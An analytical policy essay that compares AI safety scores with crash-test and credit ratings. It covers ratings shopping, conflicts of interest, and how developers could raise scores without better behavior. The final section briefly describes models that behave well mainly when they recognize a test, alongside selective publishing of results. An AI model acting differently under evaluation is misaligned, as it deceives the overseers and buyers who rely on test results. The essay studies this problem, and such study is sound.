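The latest change, which took effect in 2026, is the largest since 2009, according to Euro NCAP (2025). Testers now give each car a percentage for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety, which includes whether rescuers can open the doors. They drive the car on public roads as well as on a test track, and use computer simulations to check how it protects people of different sizes. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reported that the first two cars tested this way both got five stars. One of them, BMW's iX3, scored 95% for post-crash safety but 73% for safe driving. On a 2,000 km road trip, it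 recognized 86% of speed limit changes.

### The rating belongs to the model

Crash-test programs rate car models, not manufacturers, so the BMW iX3 has a star rating but BMW does not. ANCAP's *Safety ratings explained* warns that the safety of an untested car can't be inferred from similar cars or even from earlier generations of the same model. A buyer who uses a developer ranking to judge an untested AI model is making the same inference.

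Since 2016, Euro NCAP has given some models two ratings, one for the standard car and one for the car with an optional safety pack, so a buyer has to check which version a rating covers.

Modifications can also make a rating misleading. The mining company BHP Billiton had spent years adding equipment to its utes (pickup trucks) before it had four of them crash-tested, according to GoAuto's *BHP Billiton changes the rules* (2012). One ute had a bull bar and an internal rollover frame, and its equipment had added 250 kg. In a frontal crash, it buckled around the driver's feet, which the standard version hadn't done in an earlier test, and a rear seat belt mounting failed.

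In another test, a ute without a rollover frame tipped onto its side. The laboratory repeated the test with 35 kg added high in the cabin to imitate the weight of a frame, and this time the ute landed on its roof. These were single crashes of used vehicles, and BHP's head of safety said the results couldn't serve as a guide to all utes. But they show why the company banned most of its additions and relied on the factory version that the rating described. Businesses that add prompts, filters and tools to an AI model have the same problem, and most can't go back to the tested version because their products need those additions to work.

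### Do more stars mean fewer injuries?

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used Swedish police reports of crashes between two cars. Comparing the two drivers in the same crash largely controls for how violent the crash was. For each star level, they counted the crashes that severely injured or killed both drivers (*x*₁), only the driver of the rated car (*x*₂), or only the other driver (*x*₃). The relative risk is

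R = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) / (*x*₁ + *x*₃)

For three-star cars, the counts were 68, 59 and 140, so R was 127/208, or 0.61. R was 0.92 for two-star cars and 0.65 for four-star cars. Four stars was the highest rating any car had achieved at the time. Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer.

Some of that advantage came from weight. A heavier car protects its occupants in a collision with a lighter one, and the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars. Adjusted for weight, the figures were 0.89 for two stars, 0.75 for three and 0.70 for four. By those figures, three-star cars were 16% safer than two-star cars, and four-star cars were 21% safer.

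Star ratings had no clear link to minor injuries. The four-star cars together had only 59 severe crashes, far too few to judge individual models. Lie and Tingvall add that the correlation doesn't prove that designing a car for the test makes it safe. Companies that take safety seriously may simply do well both in the test and on the road.

Later Swedish work supports the main result. Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall (2005), in *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings*, found that each extra star was associated with a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury and a 7% lower risk of death or long-term disability, but no reduction in the risk of any injury.

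A much larger 2019 study by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, combined police reports of 202,360 crashes with emergency-care records of 57,863 injuries. Five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than two-star cars and a 40% lower risk of death, though the second figure has a margin of error of 16 points. Five-star cars are probably newer on average, and the study also found that cars had become much safer over the decades. A buyer choosing between two new cars with different ratings might therefore gain less than these figures suggest.

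The American evidence is weaker. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995) compared scores in the frontal test with the death rates of drivers who wore seat belts in real frontal crashes. It divided the cars into five equal groups by score. The worst group had a significantly higher death rate than the rest, but there were no significant differences among the other four. A buyer could have used the scores to avoid the worst fifth of cars, but not to choose among the others.

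Inconsistent tests may be part of the reason. NHTSA once crashed 12 Chevrolet Citations that had come off the production line consecutively. Their head-injury readings ranged from 495 to 954, and the legal limit was 1,000. GAO also compared NHTSA's results for 119 models with results from the manufacturers' own versions of the same test. The star ratings matched for 55% of the models on the driver's side and 45% on the passenger's.

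IIHS found a similar pattern for its small-overlap test, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) analyzed frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, weight and the driver's characteristics. Compared with drivers of cars rated "poor", the lowest rating, drivers of "marginal" cars were 5% less likely to die, those of "acceptable" cars 11% and those of "good" cars 12%. IIHS was evaluating its own test, but it probably understated the benefit, because crash databases don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the analysis had to include every kind of frontal crash.

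Both American results support using a crash rating as a minimum requirement rather than as a way to choose between two good cars. AI behavioral scores also distinguish the best and worst models from each other better than they distinguish models in the middle, although nobody has shown that the lowest-scoring models cause more harm.

### When almost every car gets top marks

By 2004, more than 95% of the cars in new American crash tests got four or five stars. The figure was 98% in 2019, according to FairWarning's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (2019). These high ratings partly reflected safer cars. GAO reported that the average chance of serious injury in the frontal test fell from 51% in 1980 to 19% in 1993. But once nearly every car does well, the ratings no longer help buyers choose or give carmakers much reason to improve.

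A car can also score well despite a serious weakness that the test doesn't measure. IIHS gave 27 vehicles its lowest rating in side crashes, mostly because they had no side airbags. GAO found that NHTSA had given 21 of them four or five stars for the same kind of crash. IIHS hit the cars with a barrier as tall as the front of an SUV, while NHTSA used a lower one and left head injuries out of its side rating, though it reported dangerous head readings separately. The lower barrier became less realistic as more Americans bought SUVs and pickups.

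NHTSA was slow to respond. It nearly finished a stricter system in 2016 but dropped the proposal under the next administration. In 2024 it added tests of features such as automatic emergency braking. These tests don't yet produce a star rating, according to *21st Century NCAP Recommendations 2.0*, a position paper from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

Europe and Australia raise the standard every three years, which keeps five stars difficult for a newly tested car to earn. Even so, 88% of new light vehicles sold in Australia in 2021 had five stars, ANCAP told the New South Wales parliament. Having so many cars share the top rating matters much more to a buyer who wants to know which car is safest than to one who only needs to know that a car meets a demanding recent standard.

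### Protecting only the side that the test hits

The small-overlap test is good evidence that ratings can change products without a law. IIHS introduced it in 2012. At the time, among cars that did well in its older test, small-overlap crashes caused about a quarter of drivers' deaths and serious injuries in frontal crashes. About 10% of the first vehicles tested were rated good, and 40% were rated poor. No other organization ran the test. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these were then rated good.

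But IIHS had only crashed the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. In 2016 it took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the other side, as IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes. These are the ratings that the passenger side would have received:

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
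| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The RAV4's structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. The difference for the Rogue was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds its door hinges tore off. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that these two vehicles had different structures on each side. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the barrier also intruded much further on the passenger's side. IIHS suspects their makers used stronger or thicker material only where the test would hit.

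Some differences between the driver's and passenger's sides had causes other than designing for the test. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen the driver's side, and the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could have been normal variation between crashes. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that meant fixing more cars sooner. Volkswagen's emissions software, by contrast, detected official tests and behaved differently during them. The protection for drivers was real, but a buyer would have been wrong to assume that a good rating covered the whole front of the car.

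The older moderate-overlap test suggests what prevents this. In that test, a barrier hits 40% of the car's width, and organizations in countries where people drive on the left run it on the other side. IIHS tried it on the passenger side of the CR-V and of the RAV4, which was the worst performer in the table, and both did well. Carmakers who sold worldwide had to protect both sides to get good ratings everywhere.

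IIHS solved the small-overlap problem by adding a passenger-side rating. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars tested for it were rated good, according to Gardnerweb's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test*, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested got a good rating on both sides. An AI tester could look for a similar weakness in models by keeping some scenarios out of the published test, or by moving familiar ones to a new setting. This could reveal, for example, that a model avoids flattering users about their essays but flatters them about their business plans.

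Until the mid-1990s, manufacturers could also choose which of two types of dummy NHTSA used. In the legally required tests of cars with airbags, the newer type gave an average head-injury reading of 268, against 482 for the older one. In cars without airbags, the newer type gave the higher reading, 667 against 492, and manufacturers seldom chose it for those cars. They argued that its high readings were misleading when the head hadn't hit anything. GAO thought it reasonable to assume that manufacturers would choose whichever dummy was likely to score better. NHTSA then required the newer type for every car.

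### Fleets that buy only five-star cars

Some large buyers require a minimum crash rating. Australia's finance minister, Penny Wong, announced in *Australian Government to Lead the Way on Safer Vehicles* (2011) that the government's new passenger cars would need five stars from July 2011. Light commercial vehicles would need four from July 2012, if vehicles with that rating could do the job. British government departments have had to buy five-star cars since the end of 2020, under the *Government buying standards for transport 2017*.

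In 2024 Australia tightened its rule to require a five-star rating from the last three years instead of the last six. ANCAP (2024) reported that 58 models on sale qualified when the change took effect. The Department of Finance's *Vehicle selection policy* lets an agency that can't find a suitable qualifying vehicle buy one that doesn't meet the rule, if it makes a written case and a senior official approves it.

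The clearest evidence that such rules change what carmakers sell comes from BHP rather than a government. In May 2012 the company decided that all its new light vehicles worldwide must have five stars. It had about 10,000 light vehicles, and its contractors, who had to follow the same rule on its sites, had another 45,000. Toyota then announced an unscheduled update to bring its HiLux ute up to five stars by October 2013, which GoAuto attributed to BHP's decision.

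The HiLux was one of Australia's best-selling utes and had four stars, as did two of its main rivals, according to The Motor Report's *BHP Billiton Announces 5-Star Safety Requirement For Entire Fleet*. The Australian government's rule can't explain the HiLux's upgrade to five stars, since it required only four for such vehicles, but competition might. GoAuto reported that the Ford Ranger, Mazda BT-50 and Volkswagen Amarok already had five stars by June 2012, so Toyota had reason to catch up even without BHP's rule. The rule may have affected the timing of the upgrade more than Toyota's decision to make it.

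Evidence for the effect of the Australian government's rule is weaker. ANCAP (2011) predicted that the rule would lead manufacturers to produce more five-star cars, and noted that fleets bought about half of all new vehicles in the country. An effect is therefore plausible, but the government's own fleet has only about 10,000 vehicles, and carmakers design most models for much larger markets. The rule may have done more by setting an example for other fleets than through the government's own purchases. Fleet Auto News reported a later survey in which about 60% of fleet managers said they required five stars.

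These rules exclude individual vehicle models, so a carmaker can keep a customer by improving that model or offering another. BHP could refuse the four-star HiLux and still buy a five-star Toyota. A minimum score for AI developers would be more like banning every Toyota because the HiLux had four stars. It would also leave buyers fewer alternatives, because there are few leading developers.

### How AI scores compare

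Crash ratings can support these rules because people agree about the harm, instruments measure it, the product stays much the same, and testers can get an ordinary sample and check their results against injury records. AI behavioral scores don't fully meet any of these conditions today. They come closest on getting an ordinary sample, and people partly agree about the harm.

Crash tests measure injuries that everyone agrees are bad. Some AI failures are almost as clear, such as inventing a drug dose or leaking a patient's records. It is less clear that OpenAI's models failed when they apologized to the nursing student for their warnings. A score that combines both kinds of behavior depends partly on the tester's values, so a buyer would have more reason to rely on separate scores for the clear failures.

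The sensors in a crash-test dummy measure force, although people still decide which injuries count and how much risk each star rating allows. Most AI scores depend on how another model judges a conversation, but some count events that a computer can record, such as whether a model used a password from outside its sandbox. AI testers have the advantage of being able to repeat a test without destroying anything. NHTSA usually crashed only one car of each model, while an AI tester can run hundreds of scenarios several times and publish the margin of error.

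A car's structure usually stays the same for years, and Euro NCAP reviews a rating if the manufacturer significantly updates the car. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and customers add their own prompts and tools. Customers who download a model's weights can keep that version for as long as they like, but most use a model that the developer or a hosting company runs and can change. A six-year rating would make no sense for a product that can change this quickly.

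AI testers can buy access as ordinary customers do, much as NHTSA buys cars from dealerships. But NHTSA takes the car away, while a commercial AI model usually stays on the company's computers, so the company could recognize a tester's account and see the questions. Practice indices are even less independent of the companies, since they use the companies' own survey answers and publications.

Even in car safety, independent testing is under pressure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants manufacturers to report their own results throughout the American program, with occasional audits, so that NHTSA can rate more cars. In the comparison of 119 models, the manufacturer's test and NHTSA's gave different star ratings in 120 cases, counting each front seat separately. The manufacturer's rating was higher in 70 cases and NHTSA's in 50. The imbalance could be chance, but it is a reason to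 keep the audits frequent.

The largest gap is in outcome data. Organizations can still publish AI scores without such data, since the crash-test programs published ratings for years before anyone could check them against injuries. But Australia didn't require five stars for its government cars until nine years after Lie and Tingvall linked European ratings to deaths and severe injuries. A government that made AI scores a condition of eligibility now would be doing so without comparable evidence.

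## What credit ratings teach

Credit rating agencies have the outcome data that AI testers lack, because a borrower either repays a loan or defaults on it. For generations, borrowers with better grades have defaulted less often. Yet regulators spent decades tying legal rules to the agencies' grades, and those grades then helped cause the 2007–08 financial crisis.

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Most ratings cover bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. On the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the best grade and BBB− is the lowest that counts as *investment grade*. Bonds rated lower are called speculative, or "junk".

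### How a private opinion gained legal force

John Moody published the first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909. Investors paid for his opinions and were free to ignore them. That began to change around 1930, when the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, started to treat bonds rated BBB or better more favorably, according to *Credit Rating Agencies* (Bradshaw, 2020).

Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. A common explanation for this move to issuer-pays is that photocopiers had made it easy to share the agencies' manuals without paying. An agency that charges issuers can publish its grades for free, so copying doesn't reduce its income. But that income comes from companies that want high grades, while the investors who use the grades want accurate ones.

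In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules to let brokers hold less capital against possible losses on highly rated bonds. The SEC had to decide whose ratings counted, so it recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Other regulators adopted this category. Money-market funds, for example, had to keep 97% of their holdings in securities with a top short-term grade.

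In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that such rules had shifted the agencies from selling information to selling what he called *regulatory licenses*. A pension fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds needs the grade even if it learns nothing from it, so an issuer that wants the fund's money will pay for one. Partnoy thought this explained why the agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s while failing to foresee a series of defaults, including that of Orange County, California.

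Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, had already made a similar complaint in 1995, when he told an SEC training institute that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in his industry. His criticism is more credible because Moody's was profiting from the rules.

Other scholars put less blame on the law. Hill (2004), in *Regulating the Rating Agencies*, disputed Partnoy's theory and thought the agencies provided useful information. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, blamed inflated grades mainly on issuers paying for them. But *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, concludes that legal reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. The two causes can reinforce each other, since a legal advantage makes a high grade worth more to an issuer, and an issuer that pays for its own rating can hire whichever agency will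 give it a high one.

### Shopping for the best grade

Published grades can be too high even if every rater is honest. An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then pay for and publish only the most favorable one. McGuire described the practice after he left Moody's: "The banks pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating."

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70. Each rater makes honest mistakes and is equally likely to give it 60, 70 or 80. An issuer that consults two raters publishes an 80 unless both give it less, which happens 4 times in 9. These are the results for one, two and three raters:

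| Raters consulted | Average published score | Chance of publishing an 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 74.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 76.7 | 70% |

If a law gave special treatment to bonds that scored 80, this bond would have a 70% chance of qualifying once its issuer had consulted three raters, even though it doesn't deserve the treatment.

The bias depends on how much the raters disagree. If they gave only 69, 70 or 71, the best of three would average 70.7, and issuers would gain little by shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, used this to explain why ratings inflation became a problem in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. Raters tend to agree about simple bonds, but the newer securities were complicated enough for honest raters to reach different answers. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, more competition among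 raters makes the bias worse because issuers have more ratings to choose from. Letting investors order the ratings reduces the bias, but investors may not pay enough to keep the raters in business.

Investors who know about ratings shopping can discount a published grade, but a law that simply specifies "AAA" makes no such adjustment. *Credit Rating Agencies*, Mandel's 2020 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, cites evidence that investors demand higher interest on bonds whose ratings are biased upward and trust a security less when only one agency has rated it.

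### When a high grade is worth more than the information in it

Giving high ratings a legal advantage can corrupt a rater even when it has no competitors and issuers can't shop for a better rating. Opp, Opp and Harris showed how in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). The invented example below simplifies their argument.

A rater has 100 clients, each issuing one bond. Half the bonds are safe and half are risky, and finding out which kind a bond is costs the rater $1,000. A top grade from an honest rater saves a safe issuer $10,000 in interest, because investors believe it. The law also gives every top-rated bond an advantage worth a certain amount to its issuer. The rater can charge issuers the full value of a grade.

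In a market of 100 bonds, an honest rater investigates them all and sells 50 top grades, while a dishonest rater sells 100 without investigating. Investors realize that the dishonest rater's grades mean nothing, so they don't charge its clients less interest. Those clients are paying only for the legal advantage of a top grade.

| Legal advantage per bond | Profit from honest grading | Profit from giving everyone the top grade |
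|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| $5,000 | $650,000 | $500,000 |
| $10,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

Once the legal advantage exceeds $8,000 per bond, the rater makes more money by giving everyone the top grade. This is true even if it loses its reputation, because its clients then only need the law to accept the grade, whether or not investors believe it.

Opp, Opp and Harris found that a smaller legal advantage for high ratings can make ratings either more or less informative. They therefore argue that the danger of using ratings in law increases as a high grade becomes worth more, and that legal use doesn't always ruin them.

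### What happened when issuers paid and raters competed

In July 1974, S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings, which let researchers test whether who pays affects the grade. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared S&P's and Moody's grades for the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, only Moody's charged issuers, and its grades were higher than S&P's. After the switch, S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's grades too.

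The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it expected a larger fee or because the issuer had more to gain from a better grade.

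Higher grades aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after agencies switched to charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. An issuer that pays for a rating may share more confidential information, some of which could justify a better grade. The issuers with the most to gain might share the most, so even the pattern Jiang and colleagues found doesn't prove the higher grades were wrong.

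Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the growth of Fitch to test whether competition between raters makes ratings more accurate. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn checked whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch had gained more market share.

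They found that the two agencies' grades rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's grades also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn thought it unlikely that Fitch's growth in industries with harder-to-predict defaults explained the result, because accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew. They suggested instead that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and has less reason to do so when competition reduces those profits.

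The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) uses the same measure of competition but finds no link between competition and inflated grades after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that between 2000 and 2016, S&P's and Moody's grades were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Licensing more raters is therefore not a dependable way to make them stricter.

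### The right order at the wrong level

The agencies' best defense is that their grades have put borrowers in roughly the right order. Partnoy cites a study of American corporate bonds from 1900 to 1943, in which about 10% of those with Moody's top grade defaulted, compared with more than 40% of those rated Ba, the highest junk grade. S&P's more recent figures also show more defaults at lower grades. Partnoy replies that anyone who follows market prices and reads the news could produce grades that order borrowers about this well. That may be true, but a simple public grade can be useful to people who don't have time to follow the news about thousands of borrowers.

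Mortgage securities were a harder test of credit ratings. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Investors with the safest claims were paid first, and those with the riskiest absorbed the first losses, so the safest claims could earn an AAA grade even if many of the loans were poor. Banks then combined some of the riskier claims from different pools and divided them again into securities called collateralized debt obligations.

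The safety of the best claims depends on whether the loans fail together. Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a security loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%. If the loans always default together, because a fall in house prices would affect both borrowers, the chance is 10%. House prices fell across the United States, and Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate. The commission called the three big agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

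Mandel argues that the agencies did better than this suggests. He found that securities of these two kinds that Moody's and S&P rated higher in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years. He thinks it is reasonable to expect agencies to judge relative risk within a sector, since they can't predict how severe a recession will be.

But the rules relied on the level of each grade as well as the order of the grades. From 2001, American banks generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 of business loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities with one of the top two grades. Suppose the AAA securities lost $5 per $100 and the BBB ones lost $60. The grades would be in the right order, but a bank that held only AAA securities would have lost about three times the capital it had set aside for them.

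An investor choosing between two mortgage securities could have used their ratings to judge which was safer. But a regulator who treated AAA as nearly risk-free, or an investor choosing between an AAA mortgage security and an AAA corporate bond, needed the grade to mean the same thing across sectors and over time. A ranking of AI developers has the same limitation. It can correctly show that one company is more careful than another, but a legislator can't tell from it whether either is careful enough to be excused from an audit.

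The capital rules also made the error more damaging, because they favored the same securities for every bank and so gave many banks a reason to make the same mistake at once. Without those rules, investors might have differed more in whether they trusted the grades.

### Taking ratings out of the law

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required federal agencies to replace the references to credit ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness.

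*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) describes what replaced credit-rating requirements in financial regulation. A bank must now decide for itself whether an issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". It can consult a credit rating, but it must also consider other evidence and document its reasoning, and it must do more work for larger or more complicated investments. The board of a money-market fund must examine an issuer's finances, access to cash, ability to survive a crisis and competitive position, and determine that the security carries minimal credit risk. Credit union supervisors suggest looking at several sources, including the extra interest investors demand on a bond compared with a safe one.

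These standards require more work and judgment than checking a letter grade. Partnoy considers the banking reform the best example of success, because the regulators also explained how to manage without ratings. Many other institutions kept relying on ratings. Federal highway loans still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies, and the Federal Communications Commission wrote a new rule in 2016 that depended on a BBB− rating. Section 939A didn't apply to state laws, and the California public employees' pension fund increased its reliance on the big three agencies in 2015.

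Even the Federal Reserve went back to ratings when it set up an emergency program to buy corporate bonds during the pandemic in 2020. Mandel notes that the program's eligibility rules referred to the major agencies' grades. A central bank that needs to judge hundreds of companies in a few weeks has few alternatives. Lawmakers who adopt a rating as a temporary measure should therefore expect trouble removing it.

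The agencies did well despite legal settlements. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims that it had defrauded investors, and Moody's settled a similar case in 2017, though neither settlement included a finding of fraud. Between the signing of the Dodd-Frank Act and January 2017, Moody's shares rose by about 355%, compared with 112% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Partnoy sees this as evidence that ratings remain valuable as licenses. High profits could also mean that investors find the ratings useful, but he cites research finding that they became less informative after the reform.

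A similar dispute has since arisen over private credit, meaning loans that investment firms make directly to companies. American life insurers hold many of these loans, and state rules still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs. Some of the ratings are issued in private letters, often by smaller agencies. In 2025 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that these agencies might have a commercial incentive to inflate grades. Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, compared the practice to what had happened before 2007. The state regulators' association has adopted a procedure that lets its analysts challenge ratings that look too generous. Nobody can yet compare most of these grades with losses over a full recession, so the extent of any inflation is uncertain.

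### Who pays for AI ratings

The best-known AI ratings don't depend on fees from the companies they cover. Donors fund the Future of Life Institute, and the largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Taxpayers fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University funds and grants pay for many academic tests.

This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, and its index now grades his company xAI. The F that xAI received in July 2026 does not suggest favoritism, but credit ratings show why such links matter. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examines two shareholders that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important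 investments more favorably than S&P did.

Some AI raters also have dealings with the companies they assess. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework and then scored it, and OpenAI paid for the computation that METR used to investigate OpenAI's systems. Both facts are public, so readers can take them into account when judging the results, but that judgment would be lost if a law relied on the results automatically.

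AI raters could also struggle to fund their work, because no single buyer has much reason to pay for scores that anyone can read for free. The same problem may have pushed credit agencies to charge issuers. Donations are enough for an index of nine companies that relies mainly on public documents, but a rating used in law would need confidential evidence and regular updates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so one round for nine companies would cost at least $9 million. Developers can afford that more easily than most charities, and they would benefit most from a good result.

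The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would have the largest developers hire and pay the licensed organizations that audit them. Weil criticizes this arrangement.

The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would avoid this, but it would be open to Mandel's objections to a similar plan for credit ratings, in which a central body would assign agencies at random. A rater that gets work regardless of quality has less reason to do it well, and the government would have to decide which raters are good enough to include. A fund could pay more to raters whose past grades proved accurate, but there is little to check grades of AI developers against.

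### How much of the lesson applies to AI

Ratings shopping could bias AI scores more than it biases ratings of ordinary bonds, because AI testers disagree so much. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the method for scoring a model's answers, its rate of unsafe answers typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three independent results is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than the average. A developer that commissioned three tests and published only the best might therefore improve its reported rate by about 13 points without changing its model. This estimate is rough, since it comes from open-weight models and assumes that the three methods are independent.

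Ratings shopping works only if the developer controls which results become public. The AI Safety Index chooses which companies to grade and publishes every score, so a developer can't suppress a bad one. A developer can still advertise whichever index ranks it highest, and a tender that accepted any recognized rating would encourage this. A buyer could avoid this by naming the test in advance or by requiring bidders to disclose every outside test they had commissioned.

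A legal advantage could also be very valuable. If a good grade excused a developer from a $1 million annual audit, it would be worth at least that much, and more if it also let the company release a product months earlier. Today's practice indices don't offer such an advantage, so their record is little evidence of how independent they would remain if they did. Using a score as a small part of a tender creates less pressure, but a few points could still be worth millions if the government contract is large.

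Instead of credit ratings, Partnoy would have regulators look at the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond, because investors lose money if they misjudge the risk. AI has no close equivalent, since no market price reflects how likely a model is to deceive a customer or leak data. Insurance premiums might eventually do so for some risks, but insurers would first need to see enough losses to set them.

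Credit agencies also get much clearer feedback than AI raters do. They rate thousands of borrowers, and anyone can count the defaults. Even so, Becker and Milbourn describe the feedback as slow and imprecise, because defaults are rare and can come years after the rating. An AI rater that grades nine companies on their plans for preventing a catastrophe may get no feedback until one happens. If such a rater became too generous, its clients and the government could keep relying on its grades for much longer than banks relied on the AAA ratings of mortgage securities.

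## How developers can raise a score without behaving better

Once a score affects contracts, developers have a reason to raise it, and they can do so without making their models behave better. A developer can publish only its best result, train on cases like those in the test, or sell a model that behaves well mainly when it recognizes a test. A model can learn to recognize tests without anyone at the company intending it.

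### Why effort moves to what the score covers

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem in 1991. Rewarding one part of a job produces more of that part and may produce less of the rest. A school that pays teachers by exam results, for example, may get better results but less teaching of what the exams don't cover.

Suppose a developer puts effort *t* into behavior that a test covers and effort *u* into behavior that it doesn't. Each unit of either earns the developer *b*, because customers eventually notice good behavior. Each unit of *t* also earns a reward *w* through the score. The total cost is ½(*t*² + *u*² + 2*stu*), where *s* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and computers. The developer makes the most profit when

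*t* = *b*/(1 + *s*) + *w*/(1 − *s*²)

*u* = *b*/(1 + *s*) − *sw*/(1 − *s*²)

A larger reward for the score always increases *t*, and it reduces *u* whenever the two compete. With *b* = 12 and *s* = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for the score (*w*) | Effort on tested behavior | Effort on untested behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

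Total effort rises even as the untested part falls to zero, so customers may still be better off. In this example, they are worse off only if a unit of untested effort is worth more than twice as much to them as a unit of tested effort (in general, more than 1/*s* times as much). A hospital could easily be worse off if the test covered flattery but not invented drug doses.

The table assumes that all effort on tested behavior improves that behavior. A developer can also spend money on raising the score alone, for example by repeating a test until it gets a lucky result. It will do so only if the higher score is worth more than the cost.

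The value of a higher score depends on how buyers use it. Suppose a government contract would bring $20 million in profit. The tender gives five of its 100 points to the AI Safety Index, and each tender point raises a bidder's chance of winning by two percentage points. Raising the index score by 0.1 is then worth about $47,000. If the government instead requires a score of at least 1.0, and a company at 0.95 would have a 30% chance of winning if it could bid, the same increase is worth $6 million to that company. It is worth nothing to a company already at 2.0. When a score only informs readers, raising it may attract some customers and recruits, but there is no cutoff at which a small increase is worth millions.

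### Publishing only the best result

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks models by how much people like their answers, not by how safely the models behave. It shows a user two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a rating for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that a few developers had privately tested many unreleased variants and could choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In the first three months of 2025, Google tested 10 and Amazon 7, according to The Decoder.

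In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. In a test on the real site, two identical copies of one model got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

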